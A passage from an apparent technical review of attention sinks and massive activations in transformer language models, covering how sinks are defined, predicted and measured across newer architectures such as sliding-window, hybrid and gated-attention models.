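Yang and Song found that the spectrum of singular values reflects more than a single extreme activation. They compared prompts at the same layer of the same model and predicted whether a sink would form in the next layer. Adding the spectrum to measurements of attention raised average precision, a measure of how well the prompts were ranked, from 0.857 to 0.913. Much of this improvement remained when they also gave the predictor simple measures of the largest activation. The improvement was less reliable for predictions two layers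 ahead, where the gain on 372 new Qwen3 prompts was 0.102, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.223.

*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that layer 11 of Evo, a model trained on DNA, shows the jump in activation size and loss of directions that the compression account predicts, so the study uses the vectors from layer 10. This observation fits the account but does not test the cause it proposes. Standardization restored the apparent quality of late layers in BERT and GPT-2, so it would be worth checking whether it does the same for Evo's layer 11.

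### Sink weight as a measure of head activity

Fu and colleagues measured a head's activity as the share of its attention that does not go to the sink. On 500 mathematics problems, they found that activity was spread less evenly across heads in larger models of the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families.

First-token attention does not measure how much the other tokens add to a head's output. A head can put almost no attention on the first token and still output almost nothing if the other tokens' value vectors cancel out. This may be why the norm of a head's output identified removable heads better than first-token attention did in the tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

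Sinks other than the first token also complicate the measure. Fu and colleagues suggest subtracting the attention on every token that attracts attention but contributes little. Punctuation may not fit that description, because it can collect information from the words before it. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* reports that training after the initial stage amplifies the effects of secondary sinks. A measure based only on the first token could therefore make a base model and its chat version look more alike than they are.

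### Measures that fail on newer architectures

When researchers have tested older findings on newer models, the broad pattern has usually held but the details have differed. Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in Llama 3 and Mistral as well as in Llama 2, but the way the first attention layer marks the first token was unique to Llama 2. Mao and colleagues found that the approximation used to explain the step-up layer in Llama 2 fails in Qwen models.

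Newer attention designs can make the definition of a sink unusable. Yang and Song define a sink as forming in the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token more than 30% of their attention, averaged over later tokens. This definition fails in the sliding-window layers of gpt-oss, where attention to the first token drops to zero once that token leaves the window. Yang and Song therefore measured the effect of their spectral edits only in later layers with full attention.

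Only every fourth of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers uses full attention. With 256-token texts, 11 of 50 prompts had a sink in layer 16, none in layer 20, 11 in layer 48, and none in layer 52. Of the 27 prompts that had a sink anywhere, only 5 still had it at the next full-attention layer. A small change in attention around the 50% threshold can look like a disappearance, so the underlying attention may vary less than these counts. Still, no single layer marks the start of a lasting sink. This fits the earlier finding that hybrid models produce a large activation separately for each softmax layer when those layers are far enough apart.

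The explanation of repetition failures would need a different first step in gpt-oss. Suppose a head has a sink logit of 2 and gives the repeated token a score of 0. A single token gets

$$\frac{1}{1+e^2} \approx 12\%$$

of the attention, while 1,000 repeats together get more than 99%. The head's output is about eight times as long for the repeats, so the model has a way to distinguish them from a single token. Gated softmax attention has no such difference, because its weights still sum to one and its gate depends only on the current token's vector. Repeats could therefore still resemble a first token, but they may do less harm if the model no longer creates massive activations. The proof does not cover the linear layers of hybrid models.

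Compression would also need another explanation in models without massive activations. In the example with 100 tokens, replacing the value of 2,000 with 38.5, the maximum reported for Qwen3-Next, reduces the first token's share of the total from 91% to 1.4%. Outlier dimensions could still produce apparent compression. If every token had a value of 100 in the same dimension, that direction would account for at least 71% of the total. Subtracting the average vector would remove this effect if the value were the same for every token. Outlier dimensions persist in Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss, so the warning about cosine similarity still applies to both models.

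Measuring a head's activity from its attention weights requires knowing where the unused attention goes. Fu and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4 despite the sink logit. If a head gives 50% of its attention to the logit and 20% to the first token, its activity is 0.3 if the first token also acts as a sink and 0.5 if it doesn't. They suggest checking whether the token has a short value vector, but this test won't work in DeepSeek-V4, where normalization gives every stored entry a similar length. In a gated model, activity is the gate value multiplied by the share of attention outside any remaining sinks. The length of a head's output after the output matrix can be compared across heads in all these designs without first deciding which token is the sink.
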